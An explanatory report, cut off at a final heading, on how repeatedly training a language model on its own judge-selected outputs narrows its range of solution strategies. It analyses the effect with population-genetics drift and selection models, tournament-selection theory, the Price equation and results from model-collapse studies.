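# Loss of behavioral diversity when a model is repeatedly trained on its own selected outputs

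## What is the training loop, and how is behavioral diversity measured?

A self-training loop improves a language model by training it on text it wrote. The developer samples several attempts at a task from the model, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then produces the next batch, and each pass is called a round. The judge can be a program that checks answers, a reward model (a second network trained to predict human ratings), another language model, a majority vote among the attempts, or a person. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, also allows outside judges, provided the loop runs without continuous human labeling. This report also includes loops in which a person scores every attempt, because that person plays the same mathematical role as a program.

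Behavioral diversity is the range of ways a model carries out a task. A training loop can raise a model's accuracy and still leave it with fewer ways of reaching a correct result. Small biological populations similarly lose genetic variants through chance and natural selection. Particle filters, which are statistical methods that track a hidden quantity by repeatedly copying their better guesses, also lose variety among those guesses. Both fields have developed mathematics to describe the loss, and applying it to model training requires a clear description of the loop and a way to count behaviors.

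### One round with eight attempts

A strategy is a class of outputs that approach a task in the same way, whatever their wording. For example, a model might be asked how many cows are on a farm with 20 animals, all chickens or cows, and 56 legs in total. It can write two equations and solve them. It can suppose that all 20 animals are chickens, count 40 legs, and replace a chicken with a cow for every two missing legs. Or it can go through a table of combinations until the legs total 56. These are three different strategies, and all of them give the answer of eight cows.

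The model's policy is the probability distribution over its possible responses to this prompt. Suppose half of its attempts are correct, and of those, 70% use equations, 20% use the all-chickens supposition and 10% use the table. The developer samples K = 8 attempts, and a program checks each final number against the correct answer, 8. Four pass, of which three use equations, one uses the supposition and none uses the table. Each attempt has a 5% chance of being a correct table solution, so a sample of eight contains none about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

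The three strategies now make up 75%, 25% and 0% of the passing attempts, compared with 70%, 20% and 10% under the policy. The program checked only the final number, so it didn't cause that shift. A real round covers thousands of prompts, and what a model learns on one prompt carries over to others, so one unlucky draw doesn't normally erase a strategy.

### Three versions of the loop

The simplest version keeps every passing attempt and fine-tunes a model on them, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each question in a dataset, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned on it, and repeated. On addition problems, the model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained without written reasoning.

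Some details of STaR matter for diversity. The model made a single attempt at each question, choosing the most likely token at each step, so less common lines of reasoning had little chance to appear. Each round restarted training from the original pretrained model, so the rounds passed on data but not weights. Because a model in this kind of loop learns nothing from questions it always fails, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answers to those questions as hints and had it reason backward.

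Later variants sample more solutions per problem. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws K solutions per problem in a single pass and keeps all the correct ones. Its own loop drew 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds, and kept the original solutions and the correct ones from earlier rounds in the training set. These methods derive from expert iteration, in which an apprentice imitates a slower, stronger expert and then replaces it. STaR uses an answer check in place of the expert.

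*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that keeping every output that passes skews the accepted set toward easy prompts when each prompt gets the same number of attempts. With eight attempts, a prompt the model solves 90% of the time contributes about seven examples. A prompt it solves 5% of the time contributes fewer than one on average, so the model learns that prompt only from whichever strategy happens to succeed.

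Best-of-K training is stricter because it keeps only the top-scoring response to each prompt. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples K responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, fine-tunes on the top-scoring ones and repeats the process. In one such round, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) samples 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts and trains on the 2,048 top-scoring responses. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, uses the name "rejection sampling" for this rule as well.

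On the farm problem, best-of-8 would keep one attempt where the pass/fail filter kept four. If the reward model scores equations even slightly above the other methods, an equation solution is kept whenever the batch contains a correct one, because only the ranking matters. Dong and colleagues also state that the ideal solution of their objective is a policy that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output. Practical runs move toward this policy but don't reach it.

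Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dispenses with the separate fine-tuning set. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and a policy-gradient update, a small adjustment of the model's weights, makes rewarded attempts more likely. The common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the K attempts at one prompt with each other. In the form that Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, set out, each attempt gets an advantage:

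advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If four of eight attempts pass, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1 and each failure about −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.6 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, which multiplies each advantage by the gradient of that attempt's log-probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that clipping limits how far one update can move the policy, and that the group average replaces a separate value network.

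GRPO is similar to STaR. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR's filter approximates a policy gradient in which failed attempts get zero reward and contribute nothing to the gradient. GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely. Both methods reward all correct attempts equally. Lochab and colleagues prove that a policy that always uses equations and one that spreads evenly over all three strategies can therefore both reach the maximum score under the RLVR objective, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

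### Why counting words misleads

Distinguishing strategy from phrasing requires a rule for when two solutions use the same strategy. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint (coordinates or classical geometry, for example). They had 17 annotators label 80 pairs of solutions. Two annotators labeled each pair and agreed on 80% of them, so the definition is usable but leaves some cases unclear.

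Word-level measures require much less computation. They count the short word sequences that two texts share, or compare the texts as vectors of numbers. Lee and colleagues found that these measures can overstate or understate how much texts differ. In one example, two solutions use the same discriminant argument but arrange their algebra differently, while a third uses another mechanism in similar notation. The measures put the two discriminant solutions further apart than the pair with different mechanisms.

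Part of the difficulty is that correct solutions to the same problem all restate its conditions and format the answer. The median word overlap in the annotated problems was 61%, which obscures the few lines where the methods differ. Another difficulty is that even light paraphrasing pushed pairs of solutions with the same approach further apart than pairs with different approaches.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.88 during training between the variety of word sequences and the model's token-by-token uncertainty. Agreement among measures that are easy to compute, like these, doesn't show that they capture diversity of strategy, because they can all reflect changes in wording and miss changes in strategy.

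Better measures exist, but they have drawbacks. Lee and colleagues had a language model sort correct solutions into approaches, and it matched the human labels 85% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares model solutions with a human-coded list of strategies for each problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks whose checker returns both whether a solution is correct and which solution it is, so distinct solutions can be counted exactly without anyone judging whether two are the same. In some of these tasks, though, a different "mode" is a different valid answer, such as another coloring of a graph, rather than a different method.

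Measured diversity depends on how finely researchers choose to divide strategies. Under the grading prompt in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), two solutions also count as different when they share a general approach but differ in crucial intermediate steps, so solving the farm equations by substitution and by elimination might count as two strategies. A diversity figure therefore means little on its own, and comparing a model before and after training works only if the same rule applies both times.

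### Four measures, one example

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the strategies' shares of the correct attempts, so they sum to one. In the farm problem, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the success rate is 0.5.

**Pairwise diversity** is the probability that two random correct attempts use different strategies, 1 − Σp². Here it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. It is zero when all correct attempts use the same strategy, and two thirds when three strategies are equally common. Splitting the equations strategy into substitution (0.4) and elimination (0.3) would raise it to 0.70 with no change in the model.

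**The effective number of strategies** is 1/Σp² = 1/0.54 ≈ 1.85. The model has three strategies but is about as varied as one that divides its attempts evenly between two. This measure and pairwise diversity both square each strategy's share, so rare strategies barely affect them. Losing a strategy with a 1% share lowers pairwise diversity by at most 0.02, so detecting such losses requires tracking rare strategies individually.

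**Entropy**, −Σp ln p, gives rare strategies more weight. It is 0.80 here (1.16 in bits). Papers on language models often use the word to mean uncertainty over the next token, averaged along the text. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared a model called ProRL with the model it was trained from. Token entropy had risen from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of final answers had fallen from 1.30 to 0.66. Answer entropy also differs from strategy entropy. It includes wrong answers, so it can fall simply because accuracy improves, and it can't distinguish the three strategies on the farm problem, which all end in the same answer.

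**Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For independent attempts, it equals 1 − (1 − success rate)^k. At a success rate of 0.5, this gives 0.5 for one attempt, 0.75 for two and 0.996 for eight. In practice the success rate is estimated from a sample of attempts, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the estimate in this formula underestimates pass@k on average. The standard fix is to compute the probability that k attempts drawn without replacement from the sample all fail, then subtract it from 1. If four of eight sampled attempts pass, the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 6/28 ≈ 0.79.

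Pass@k does not depend on the shares. Suppose some rounds of training raise the success rate to 0.9 and change the shares to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. Pass@2 rises from 0.75 to 0.99, while pairwise diversity falls from 0.46 to 0.34, the effective number from 1.85 to 1.51, and entropy from 0.80 to 0.64. The number of distinct correct strategies in a batch isn't much better as a measure of diversity. Its expected value in eight attempts rises from 1.87 to 2.05, because a model that is right more often produces more correct attempts, among which more strategies can appear. d'Aliberti and colleagues prefer pairwise diversity for this reason.

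A model can have high accuracy and low diversity. D'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at 128 graph-coloring problems from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All were correct, but 95.1% of the pairs of attempts at the same problem gave the same coloring, for a pairwise diversity of about 0.05.

### Populations and particles

A particle filter might track a vehicle from noisy sensor readings. It keeps a set of guesses about the position, the particles, and weights each by its fit to the latest reading. It then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so good guesses get copied and poor ones vanish. A population under natural selection has the same structure, and so does the loop:

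| Self-training loop | Biological population | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled attempt | Individual | Particle |
| Strategy | Genetic variant | State that a particle represents |
| Judge's score | Fitness | Weight |
| Round | Generation | Resampling step |
| Fresh outside data | Immigration | New particles from outside the current set |

The "population" in this table is the set of examples that one model trains on, not a group of models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, gives a precise version of the biological column. The training loop draws n samples from the current model, adds m samples of real data, and sets the next model's probabilities equal to the frequencies in the combined pool. Without the real data, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of chance change in a population of fixed size. The m real samples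 act as immigrants, as they also do in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026).

The match is exact only if the model copies its training sample perfectly. After the round on the farm problem, a perfect copier would use equations 75% of the time, the supposition 25%, and the table never again. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the equivalence for a model that stores only word frequencies and gives unseen words a probability of zero. Neural networks copy less exactly. Gilestro found that some gave probability to items that had never appeared in their training data, while others shifted probability toward the most common items. A GRPO update also moves the policy only part of the way toward the sampled attempts, so one round may not equal one full generation.

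## Why does variety shrink even when the judge has no preference?

A judge has no preference among strategies if an attempt's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on the strategy it uses. On the farm problem, this would mean that equations, the all-chickens supposition and the table lead to the right answer equally often. The model would still end up using only one of them if the loop ran long enough, because of drift. Each round trains on a finite sample whose mix of strategies differs a little from the model's, and the next round starts from the sample's mix.

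### The Wright–Fisher model

Applied to self-training, the Wright–Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed around 1930, draws n accepted attempts independently from the current policy each round. Each strategy's frequency among those attempts becomes its new share. The model leaves out judge preferences, outside data and copying errors.

Take a strategy with share p. The number of times it appears in n draws follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the new share, so:

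- the expected new share is p
- the variance of the new share is p(1 − p)/n
- the probability that the sample misses the strategy entirely is (1 − p)ⁿ

A strategy's expected share therefore stays constant, but its actual share drifts at random. If the model copies perfectly, a share that reaches 0 or 1 stays there, and the drift eventually takes every share to one of these values. Because the expected share never changes, the probability that a strategy's share reaches 1 equals its starting share.

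The effect on pairwise diversity follows from picking two random attempts from the new policy. Each pick amounts to choosing one of the n training samples. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same sample, so the strategies match. Otherwise they land on two separate samples, which are independent draws from the old policy and differ with probability H, the old pairwise diversity. Therefore:

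expected new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × H

After t rounds, the expected diversity is the starting value times (1 − 1/n)ᵗ. The rate of decline depends only on n, not on the number of strategies.

Suppose the sample size n is 100 and one strategy has a share of 1%. The sample contains one copy of it on average, but the probability of no copies is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, of exactly one 0.37, and of two or more 0.26. The strategy has a more than 80% chance of disappearing within ten rounds and a 99% chance of disappearing eventually. Overall diversity falls much more slowly. It drops by just under 10% on average over ten rounds and takes 69 rounds to halve (about 0.69n). If the policy starts with many strategies, it takes about 2n rounds on average, here 200, until only one is left.

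Drift slows in proportion to sample size, so in short loops with large samples it mainly threatens rare strategies. With n = 10,000, drift over the 16 rounds that STaR ran on addition problems would reduce pairwise diversity by only 0.16%. But a strategy that started with a single copy among those 10,000 samples would have a nearly 90% chance of disappearing by the end.

### Words, chains of learners and model collapse

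Researchers applied this model to learning well before language models were trained on their own text. In *Words as alleles*, Reali and Griffiths (2010) treated competing words as gene variants and showed that when each learner estimates word frequencies from the previous learner's speech, the frequencies can follow Wright–Fisher drift. Even when no word is better than another, the model reproduces the S-shaped curve of language change and the link between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction.

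In *Structural Drift*, Crutchfield and Whalen (2012) studied chains in which each learner infers a model from its predecessor's output and generates data for its successor. They tracked the order of symbols as well as their frequencies, and found that a chain can stop changing without losing any symbol. For example, a source that strictly alternates 0 and 1 has no randomness, so every learner recovers it exactly. A language model that always combines the same steps in the same order has likewise lost its variety, however many different steps it uses.

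*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the subject widely known as model collapse. The paper defines early collapse as the loss of rare events in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, the model converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. The paper identifies finite sampling as the primary cause and the limits of the model and the training procedure as secondary causes.

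Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained each generation on text from the one before. Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. The experiment had no judge, but it doesn't isolate drift, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations instead of sampling. This gave common text an advantage from the start.

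Selection sometimes explains collapse better than drift does. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) interpreted the loss of rare words from such loops as Wright–Fisher fixation, which happens through random drift, but attributed collapse in their own chain of image generators to selection. The guidance scale, a setting that trades variety for closeness to the prompt, had the most influence. A high setting acted as if each round kept only the 5% of images with the most fine detail.

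### When only part of the data changes

Developers sometimes replace only part of a training set at a time. Riis analyzes a text corpus in which a model that copies word frequencies rewrites a fraction α each round. In the main version of the theorem, the old part of the corpus keeps its word frequencies exactly, and a batch of n generated words supplies the new part. The expected share of a word with current share p again stays constant, and its variance per round is α²p(1 − p)/n, so replacing a quarter of the corpus produces a sixteenth of the variance of full replacement. If the new batch misses the word, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the word remains in the old part and its share falls only to 1 − α of what it was.

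Riis's appendix has a harsher version, in which chance also decides which of the corpus's n words stay. The variance is then about α(2 − α)p(1 − p)/n, so replacing a quarter of the corpus at a time slows drift only by a factor of about 2.3. Words do go extinct in this version. Partial replacement delays extinction but doesn't change its probability, which is 1 − p for a word with share p.

Riis also ran the loop on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47%, 45% and 41% of their vocabularies remained. Replacing a quarter of the text per round left 83% to 86%. Only 17% to 21% of three-word sequences survived full replacement, because all three words have to survive and then appear in the same order again. In a pilot with variant spellings inserted into Austen's text, the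 number of variants also fell, since drift removes rare errors just as it removes rare words.

### Networks that copy imperfectly

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) derives the same loss of 1/n per round, but states that this result describes neutral resampling, not neural training in general. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks follow it.

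In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived how long it takes for the first item to disappear. In their approximation, an item with starting share p is gone by round t with probability e^(−2np/t). They trained a small network to predict sequences with 30 possible states, then retrained it each round on 100,000 samples of its own predictions. Over 100 repetitions, the first state disappeared after 311 rounds on average, and the spread of these times closely matched the formula, with n equal to the number of training samples per round.

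Gilestro found larger departures from what drift predicts. A simulated learner followed (1 − 1/n)ᵗ to within 0.5%, but trained networks made copying errors that changed how quickly they lost variety. Two sequence-generating networks gave some probability to unseen items (smoothing), so they lost variety more slowly than drift predicts, though they also preserved spurious items. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and redraw images, favored its most common outputs (sharpening) and lost variety faster.

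Gilestro trained the autoencoder on 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), then trained a fresh copy each round on the previous copy's images. After 15 rounds, a separate classifier detected only one kind. Drift alone takes about 2n rounds to leave a single kind, where n is the number of training images, so it would take 15 rounds only if the training set had seven or eight images. Most of the collapse must therefore come from the sharpening.

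The Wright–Fisher model can reproduce either deviation with one extra parameter, a mutation rate for smoothing or a temperature for sharpening. Smoothing also makes the loss of variety harder to measure, because a network can give every item some probability and still get the proportions badly wrong. These experiments don't establish whether a large language model smooths or sharpens when it copies strategies. Smoothing could bring back a strategy that the sample missed, while sharpening could eliminate a strategy much sooner than the formula predicts.

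### What counts as n in a real loop

In real animal populations, family sizes vary and the total number of animals changes over time, so biologists use an effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would lose variety by drift as fast as the real one. Training loops need the same correction because the number of rows in the training file can be far from the correct n for the formula.

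Rejected attempts don't enter a fine-tuning set, so an estimate of n should start from the number of accepted samples, not K. On the farm problem, four of eight attempts passed. If the model learned each prompt in isolation, n would be 4, and diversity on this prompt would halve in 2.4 rounds. Best-of-K training keeps one attempt per prompt, so n would be 1 and a single round would remove all variety. Real models don't become deterministic that fast, so treating each prompt in isolation overstates the loss.

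A likely reason is that what a model learns on one prompt carries over to others. In the extreme case, all prompts would draw on one common stock of strategies. With 1,000 prompts and four accepted samples each, n would then be 4,000 and the half-life about 2,800 rounds. But a strategy that disappeared would disappear on every prompt at once.

Where a real loop's effective n falls between 4 and 4,000 is conjecture. One way to measure it would be to repeat the same round many times from the same starting model, calculate the variance of a strategy's share across the repeats, and divide p(1 − p) by that variance.

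Small training steps also weaken drift. If an update moves the policy a fraction η of the way toward the sample's shares, the variance is η²p(1 − p)/n, which is Riis's main formula with η in place of α. Ten updates with η = 0.1 produce about a tenth of the variance of one full round, but they use ten times as many samples, and one full round with that many samples would reduce the variance about as much.

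Duplicates reduce n, so a pool of 6,400 rows in which every text occurs 64 times drifts like a pool of 100. The reduction comes from dependence between samples, as when one attempt paraphrases another. Two independent attempts that happen to use the same strategy don't reduce n, because the formula already allows for them. Unequal training weights also lower n, and the effective sample size from particle-filter theory measures that loss.

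Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found direct evidence of duplicates in the released data of a published experiment with Gemma-2-27B, a Google model. In one round, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. The script sent identical prompts in batches with one random seed, the number that sets a random number generator's starting point. This probably caused the duplicates, because it makes the software return the same set of responses for each prompt. Liu and Han didn't determine how much the duplicates affected the experiment's results.

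They also ran their own training loop on StableLM-2-1.6B, a small language model, for three rounds of 2,100 accepted texts each. With a separate random seed for each text, the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique stayed above 0.99. With one shared seed that changed every round, it fell from 0.98 to 0.95. In a simplified model of this case, sharing the random draws raises the variance of a rare word's share about a thousandfold, so the share drifts about as much as it would with two independently sampled texts. When every round reused the same shared seed, the fraction fell to 0.15. This drop came from a consistent bias rather than drift, because repeating the draws favors the same words each round. These figures all measure variety in wording, so applying them to strategies is an extrapolation.

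More data may also help less than the formula implies. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), a larger dataset had only a modest effect on the collapse of a single self-trained model over ten rounds. Pure drift would have slowed in proportion to n. The study measured perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) rather than diversity, so this is indirect evidence that something other than sampling error dominated.

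### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

In RLVR, researchers can test the effect of a judge with no preference by rewarding each attempt on a coin toss. The usual first-order estimate predicts that the policy's entropy will stay constant, because the rewards are unrelated to how probable each attempt was. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that entropy fell. The estimate leaves out drift, whose expected effect on diversity grows with the square of the step size, but Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. This limit is proportional to a token's current probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points in one update, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2.

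Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two halves of the clipping rule separately. Under random rewards, the limit on increases in a token's probability lowers entropy, and the limit on decreases raises it. With equal limits, entropy fell overall in several model families. The direction of these effects depends on the policy, and pretrained language models show this pattern because they put most of their probability on a few tokens.

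Both papers measure entropy over text, which can fall without any change in strategy. If the same bias also affects strategies, sampling more attempts per prompt won't remove it. More attempts weaken drift, but clipping favors common tokens in every round, whatever the sample size.

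## How fast does a judge's preference narrow the strategies?

A judge that accepts one strategy more often than another pushes the shares in the same direction every round, whereas drift can raise a strategy's share in one round and lower it in the next. Even a small preference therefore adds up. How fast the strategies narrow depends on the size of the preference and on the rule that turns scores into training data.

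### The selection equation

Every attempt enters training with some weight. A pass/fail filter gives weight 1 to an attempt that passes and 0 to one that fails, so a strategy's mean weight is its pass rate. If the sample is very large and the model copies it exactly, then:

new share = old share × (strategy's mean weight / average weight of all attempts)

A share here means a share of all attempts, including wrong ones. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb derive the same equation for genetic algorithms, which are search programs that repeatedly copy and vary their better candidates. They also show that t rounds have the same effect as one round with every weight raised to the power t.

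The average weight is the same for every strategy, so it cancels out when we compare two. Suppose equations pass 90% of the time and tables 80%. Each round multiplies the ratio of equations to tables by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the selection coefficient s is 0.125. After 20 rounds the ratio has grown about tenfold (1.125²⁰ ≈ 10.5). If the two strategies started with equal shares, equations now have 91% and tables 9%.

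The speed depends only on the ratio of the two strategies' pass rates, so the same gap in percentage points narrows the strategies faster on hard tasks. If one strategy passes 2% of the time and the other 1%, the ratio of the first strategy's share to the second's doubles every round. With pass rates of 99% and 98%, that ratio takes about 227 rounds to grow tenfold.

The tenfold figure assumes that the pass rates stay at 0.9 and 0.8, as they might if each round used new problems and the model kept making the same kinds of mistakes. If the problems stayed the same, a model that copied its selected attempts perfectly would repeat only attempts that had already passed. Every attempt would then pass from the second round on, so the ratio would change only once, by a factor of 1.125. Real training falls between these cases because it makes errors rarer without eliminating them.

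If all strategies have the same pass rate, the filter doesn't change their ratios. On the farm problem, a model that exactly reproduced the distribution of accepted attempts would keep the 70:20:10 split. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses this filtered distribution as an explicit training target. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it approximates its target in a way that favors some high-probability regions and neglects others. A policy-gradient update can therefore amplify a common strategy even when the judge treats all correct answers alike.

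### When only the best attempt counts

Best-of-K training can act much faster. Take a strategy that always outscores the others. It wins a batch of K attempts whenever it appears at least once, so its share goes from p to 1 − (1 − p)^K. The combined share of all other strategies is simply raised to the power K. With K = 8:

| Starting share | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
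| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% |

A strategy with 90% of the attempts can thus almost disappear in two rounds. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* uses 32 attempts per prompt, which would take the winning strategy from 10% to 97% of the attempts in a single round.

Researchers on genetic algorithms call this rule tournament selection. Goldberg and Deb calculate that the best type takes about (ln n + ln ln n)/ln K rounds to grow from one copy to all but one of n places. For n = 10,000, that is 16.5 rounds with K = 2 and 5.5 rounds with K = 8.

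They compare tournaments with copying in proportion to fitness, the rule behind the pass/fail equation. For 256 candidates with evenly spaced fitness values, their formulas give a takeover time of about 10 rounds for pairwise tournaments and about 1,400 for proportional copying. Proportional copying slows down near the end because the remaining candidates are almost as fit as the best one. A tournament ignores the size of the difference, so it favors the best candidate just as strongly when the others are close in fitness.

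Few reward models rank one strategy above another every time. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a rare strategy's scores average 0.1 higher than the rest. It would win only slightly more than its share of batches, with a selection coefficient of about 0.06 for K = 2, 0.15 for K = 8 and 0.23 for K = 32. A larger K therefore amplifies a weak preference, and it also gives rare strategies more chances to appear.

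Blickle and Thiele (1996) proposed a way to compare selection rules by their loss of diversity, the proportion of individuals that leave no copies. For tournaments of size K, their estimate is:

loss of diversity ≈ K^(−1/(K−1)) − K^(−K/(K−1))

With K = 8, the first term is 0.743, which means the lowest-scoring 74% of individuals each get less than one copy on average. Their combined share falls from 74% to 9%, and the difference, 65%, is the estimated loss.

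That estimate is too low because it uses the expected result of selection and leaves out the chance that a good individual misses every tournament, as Motoki shows in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*. In a large population, the exact loss is 69.5% of individuals for K = 8 and 43% for K = 2, compared with an estimate of 25% for K = 2. Even with K = 1, which amounts to random copying, drift alone removes 37% of individuals.

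These percentages apply to individual attempts, not strategies. If 1,000 attempts use only three strategies, losing 70% of the attempts may leave all three strategies in place. The formula is most informative about strategies that appear only once.

### The Price equation

The same arithmetic applies to any measurable trait of a model's output. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, showed that selection changes the average value of a trait by:

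change in mean trait = covariance of fitness and trait / mean fitness

Fitness here is the training weight. Suppose the judge does not score answers on length, but half of a model's answers have 100 words and pass 80% of the time, and the other half have 200 words and pass 90% of the time. Dividing the covariance of passing and length (2.5) by the mean pass rate (0.85) shows that average length rises by about three words in one round.

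Price pointed out that the equation also works outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course depend on IQ, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enroll and those who pass. A longer version adds a term for changes in the trait itself, which would matter if the course changed the students' IQs. In a training loop, that term covers imperfect copying, such as the smoothing and sharpening that Gilestro observed.

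For a trait that is 1 when an attempt uses equations and 0 otherwise, the Price equation reduces to the selection equation. It also applies to the training weight itself. The covariance of weight with itself is its variance, so:

change in mean weight = variance of weight / mean weight

Selection can therefore raise the average weight only while attempts differ in weight.

### Where repeated curation leads

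A theorem by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, makes this long-run result precise. They had in mind image services such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures then end up in datasets that can train later models.

In their model, each round draws K outputs and a curator picks one. An output with reward r has a chance of being picked proportional to e^r, so the curator usually, but not always, prefers the better ones. The next model trains only on the picks. When K is very large, the change in one round is:

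new probability = old probability × e^r / average of e^r

This is the selection equation with e^r as the weight. If two strategies differ in reward by 0.1, each round multiplies their ratio by about 1.105, and a tenfold change takes 23 rounds. A small K slows the process, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in a round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least

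((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / highest possible e^r

as long as the reward has an upper limit. Over many rounds, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. The theorem assumes that the model can copy any distribution exactly and that sampling error is absent.

The outputs can still vary after the variance of their reward has vanished. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, if the starting model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to those outputs, with their relative proportions unchanged. If the three farm strategies tied for the highest reward, they would keep their 70:20:10 split. Pass/fail judges produce many such ties, but a reward model that gives scores to several decimal places rarely does, so the highest-scoring strategy can end up as the only one left.

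For large K, t rounds of this process give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Running more rounds therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds.

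A second experiment used the classifier's confidence as the reward, whatever class it assigned. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions grew more unequal each round. For language models, a reward for confident or clearly written solutions might similarly favor one mathematical method.

When real images made up two thirds of the training data in the confidence experiment, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a mixture can move from its reference data, but their guarantee requires the curated share to be below 1/K, which is one eighth when K = 8.

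### Keeping structure while losing variety

Selection can also preserve patterns that disappear when outputs are reused without selection. Riis proves this in a second theorem about models that learn from a shared body of text and add to it. The models predict each symbol from the few before it, but they can look several steps ahead before choosing one.

If the models publish whatever they generate, the text loses its longer patterns until a model with a short memory can reproduce it as well as one that looks further ahead. If a quality standard requires patterns that a short-memory model can't produce, those patterns persist. The standard rewards looking ahead, and the resulting text keeps the patterns that make it useful to do so.

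Riis measures the surviving structure as the gap, in bits, between blocks of the actual text and those a short-memory model would generate. One exact calculation used five symbols, predictions from the two preceding symbols, and a two-step lookahead. Without a quality standard, the gap had fallen almost to zero after 40 rounds, but with one it settled at 2.57 bits, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64.

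Text can have a large gap without being varied, though. One way to reach the maximum gap is to repeat a single sequence of 125 symbols that contains every possible three-symbol combination exactly once. After any two symbols, all five continuations are equally common, so a model that uses only the previous two symbols can't predict the next one better than chance, but a model that uses the previous three can predict it perfectly.

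Riis also saw this trade-off in text generated from Conan Doyle's works. The models filtered out words that would soon lead to a sequence that did not appear in their training text. With this filter, they continued for longer before falling back on shorter contexts, but their text became more repetitive.

Riis's theorem is therefore compatible with the one by Ferbach and colleagues. A judge that rewards correct reasoning may preserve long chains of dependent steps while reducing the number of distinct methods. But Riis's theorem concerns simple models that count symbol sequences, so applying it to language models is an extrapolation. Its guarantee for quality standards also covers only gradual scoring rules, not hard ones such as keeping the single best attempt.

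### A small advantage can still lose

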